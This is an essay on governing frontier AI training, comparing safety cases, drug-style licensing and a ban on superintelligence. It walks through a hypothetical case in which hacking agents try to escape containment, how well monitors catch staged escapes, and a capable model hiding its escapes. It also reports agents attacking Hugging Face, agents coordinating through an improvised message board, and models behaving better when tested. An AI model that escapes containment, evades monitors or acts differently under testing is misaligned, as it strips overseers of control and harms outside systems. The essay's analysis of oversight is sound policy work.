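On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. The company calls this goal aspirational because models behave in new ways at each level of ability and are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors.

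Dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made operators of offshore platforms write one and get the regulator to accept it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write them too, explaining why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case always concerns a given context. A case for training a model in a sealed environment therefore wouldn't cover the same model working for the company's staff. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

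Suppose a developer wants to continue a training run in which agents practise hacking. Its main claim might be that no agent will harm anyone else's systems before staff can stop it. The table lists three claims that support it. The details are invented, but the safeguards resemble OpenAI's.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward agents for breaking out | Staff reviewed the tasks and checked that the grader penalises cheating | They missed some tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating |
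| Agents have no route to the internet | Copies of a strong model tried to escape and failed | The model in training has since become better at hacking than those copies |
| Monitoring would stop an escape in time | The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escape attempts | The staged attempts were clumsier than real ones would be |

The developer could answer the second rebuttal by repeating the escape test with newer checkpoints and stopping the run if one escaped. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models attack its test environments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

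A safety case also has to account for how its safeguards interact. If agents escape containment in 1 run in 100 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 20, multiplying the two rates gives an undetected escape in 1 run in 2,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding it. If the monitor actually misses half of the escapes, the rate is 1 in 200, ten times the developer's estimate.

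OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't dismiss a likely serious violation within 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under those limits, the developer in the example would also have to argue that an escaped agent couldn't do much damage in about an hour.

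In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz worries most that OpenAI's guidelines rely on listing hazards. A safety case covers only the failures its writers think of, and before July 2026 few would have listed hundreds of agents cooperating through an improvised message board. He thinks the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but that even then they wouldn't be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

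### Who would judge the case

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from outside the training team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. A run must also pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors are to get enough access to check it.

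Requiring someone to argue the other side is a strength, and few outside reviews so far have had anything like it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and wants its models to succeed. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Dissenters also need to feel secure in their jobs. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had co-led its safety cases programme, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI dismissed her within about a week of publishing the guidelines. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, the next person to write a dissent report may be more cautious.

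Bringing in an outsider doesn't guarantee a proper judgement either. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. According to the review, they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire, and QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly.

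Outside evaluators would therefore be most useful for looking for weaknesses in the evidence. They could stage subtler escapes, choose which transcripts to read or look for tasks that reward cheating. OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. The developer can write the safety case itself, since it knows its systems best. Somebody outside the company needs the authority to reject a case that has no evidence for one of its claims, but that doesn't require an evaluator.

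Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, which could write common rules for safety cases. But because the developers would be creating it, the body would have to show that it could rule against them, and its standards wouldn't stop a training run unless someone enforced them.

### How drug approval reversed the default

American drug approval gives that authority to the state. From 1938 a company had to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within a set period, normally 60 days. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data. In other countries, where pregnant women took the drug, it caused severe birth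 defects in thousands of children.

Congress responded with the 1962 law. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as showing that it was safe. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug before selling it, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency didn't object.

The law also tightened control over testing. The company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States had already given it to about 20,000 patients in what it called trials. After 1962, companies had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and the agency could stop a trial. An AI law that covered only finished products would likewise miss harm done during testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

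The requirement to prove efficacy mattered a great deal. Between 1938 and 1962, companies had to provide evidence that their new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had let onto the market in those years, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug licensing depends on a defined product. The FDA approves a particular substance, at particular doses, for particular conditions. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but the substance stays the same. A general-purpose model can both write software and advise on virology. Its developer updates it, and customers connect it to new tools. A licence for a model could instead restrict how it is used, for example by forbidding agents to run without monitoring. The licence would lapse when the developer changed the model substantially.

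Licensing also needs trials that experts accept. A randomised trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but experts have not agreed on a trial that shows whether a model will escape human control. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which a drug can't do. Finally, a drug trial exposes a limited number of volunteers to risk, whereas a dangerous model may harm outsiders during the test.

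Even good drug trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including even one case. The FDA accepts this partly because a company can withdraw a drug, as Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after five years on the American market. The withdrawal came too late for many patients, but it stopped the harm from growing. A developer might be unable to withdraw a model that had copied itself elsewhere or whose weights anyone could download.

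Researchers can use trials to answer some narrower questions about AI. For example, they can randomly assign novices to work with or without a model and compare how well the two groups carry out harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a biological weapon. A regulator could require a developer to show that its safeguards remove most of the advantage the model gives novices. Licensing could begin with such risks, though this would leave out loss of control, which worries many supporters of licensing most.

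The FDA can refuse a drug because the evidence is incomplete, without proving that the drug is dangerous. No American agency has that power over AI models, and Congress would have to create it. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for AI legislation to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

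Finally, the public has to accept that some useful products will be delayed or never developed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law passed. In the late 1980s people with AIDS protested that slow approvals were killing them, and the FDA created faster routes to approval. Congress has nevertheless kept the requirement to prove efficacy. AI licensing would face similar complaints about delayed cures, and critics would also object that a foreign competitor might not wait.

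### What the developers propose

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes a federal law that comes close to licensing. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves AI, and rules that tie progress to safety. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, and complying with the law wouldn't protect them from lawsuits.

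UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the testing rule would let a regulator ban a release if a model proved too dangerous. The regulator would therefore have to find the danger. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a confidential Anthropic draft would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The pacing rule would shift more of the burden to developers, because weak safeguards could be enough for the government to act. It could stop training or deployment when a model's abilities passed a threshold and its safeguards had not improved to match.

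A few hours later, OpenAI published its own principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass a capability threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the models. It does not specify who would enforce this.

OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations. The score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into units, so it is difficult to compare companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores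 come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to TechCrunch.

A threshold needs an outside evaluator more than most parts of a licensing system do, because a developer benefits if its own tests place it just below the line. Evaluators would also have to try to break the developer's safeguards. They wouldn't have to repeat every test the developer runs. In drug regulation, companies pay for most of their own trials, and the FDA checks the data and inspects trial sites. But because there is no accepted test for loss of control, a strict regulator might have to refuse every advanced model, which would amount to a ban.

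### The case for banning superintelligence

ControlAI wants a ban openly. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, called for preventing the development of superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its argument is fairly simple:

1. Several companies are trying to build AI far more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, and leading researchers warn that it could cause human extinction.
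3. People couldn't recover from that mistake, so developers can't learn by trial and error.
4. Competition keeps any one company from stopping, so governments have to stop them all.

According to this argument, a safety case wouldn't help now because no developer could honestly write one. The politicians Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

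A ban needs a legal threshold that applies before anyone builds the forbidden system. Computing power is easiest to measure in advance, but developers need less of it as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a limit would have to drop to about 1/240 of its original level within five years to have the same effect. A limit on ability tracks the danger more closely, but a developer may not know what a model can do until it has been trained. *A Narrow Path* also proposed forbidding AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its environment. Those rules would address the danger earlier, but after the events of 2026 they would probably restrict existing models too.

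Governments would also have to detect secret work. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors could track the chips and check what the biggest sites were doing. Detection would get harder as smaller clusters became sufficient for such work, and nobody can yet reliably account for all the computing at even one cooperating frontier company.

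The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can hide violations when a treaty provides no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Other governments learned the scale of the programme largely from defectors.

Lastly, the United States, China and any other country able to build such a system would have to agree. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises. That could build some trust, but it is very far from an agreement to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

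Under a ban, inspectors would need outside evaluators to help them tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones, and to test whether models just under the limit were more capable than they appeared. Unlike in a licensing system, evaluators would not need to judge whether a superintelligent model was safe enough to release, because no test result would permit its release.

### Objections to a ban

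Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. This is a strong objection to one country stopping alone. ControlAI replies that it wants an international prohibition, and that if nobody can control superintelligence, it makes little difference who builds it. The disagreement depends on whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers. A rival that broke the prohibition would gain enormous power if the system obeyed, but would endanger itself along with everyone else if it didn't. In the second case, the rival would have a good reason to comply, provided its leaders believed the system would disobey them.

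Amodei also thinks developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He may be right, but this leaves the company to judge its own safety. Supporters of a ban want developers to have to persuade someone else that their AI is safe.

Delay would also lead to more deaths if advanced AI would have cured diseases sooner. Supporters can reply that a ban needn't affect narrower systems, including many used in medicine. That helps only if the law can separate those systems from the ones it bans, and the general-purpose models that speed up biology often speed up AI research too. How much delay is worth accepting depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that chance.

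Another worry is that chips and ideas would accumulate during a halt, making progress sudden once the halt ended. Limits on chip production would reduce this problem but make the treaty harder to agree on. The objection counts more against a short pause than against a permanent ban.

The most serious objections to a ban seem to be practical. For example, an unverified treaty could leave the most secretive country ahead. But these objections are weaker against preparing for a ban, because tracking chips and learning to inspect data centres would also help to enforce a licensing system.

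### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers have tried a voluntary version of this requirement. The early policies of three leading companies set conditions under which they would halt development if their safeguards were inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* records that by 2025 Anthropic had also committed to making an "affirmative case" for certain more capable models, which would identify the most pressing risks from models with bad aims and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This was close to a safety case, backed by a promise to pause.

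In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

One of Anthropic's reasons was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer study the most advanced models. The company also cited the difficulties Karnofsky described: inconclusive tests, security it couldn't achieve alone and weak political will. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

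Concern about competitors is a serious reason not to pause, but it applies in almost any close race. If two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause under such a rule, even if each would gladly stop provided the other did. The rule allows a pause mainly when a developer would lose little by pausing. By November, Amodei had concluded that only a law could ensure that all companies complied, according to UA.News.

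Companies still hold back voluntarily. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors applied similar standards. By August, tighter security had already delayed its research, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and said no safety incident was the cause. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and smaller-scale research continues. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

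These delays are costly enough to be more than symbolic. But each company chose when to stop, how long to stop for and what would count as ready, and it could change its mind, as Anthropic did in February.

Anthropic published the new policy, so outsiders could see that change without an evaluator. They do need an evaluator to learn whether the safeguards are good enough in January, and METR's team inside the company may see enough to judge. To check whether Anthropic has a significant lead, METR would also have to see unreleased models from Anthropic's competitors.
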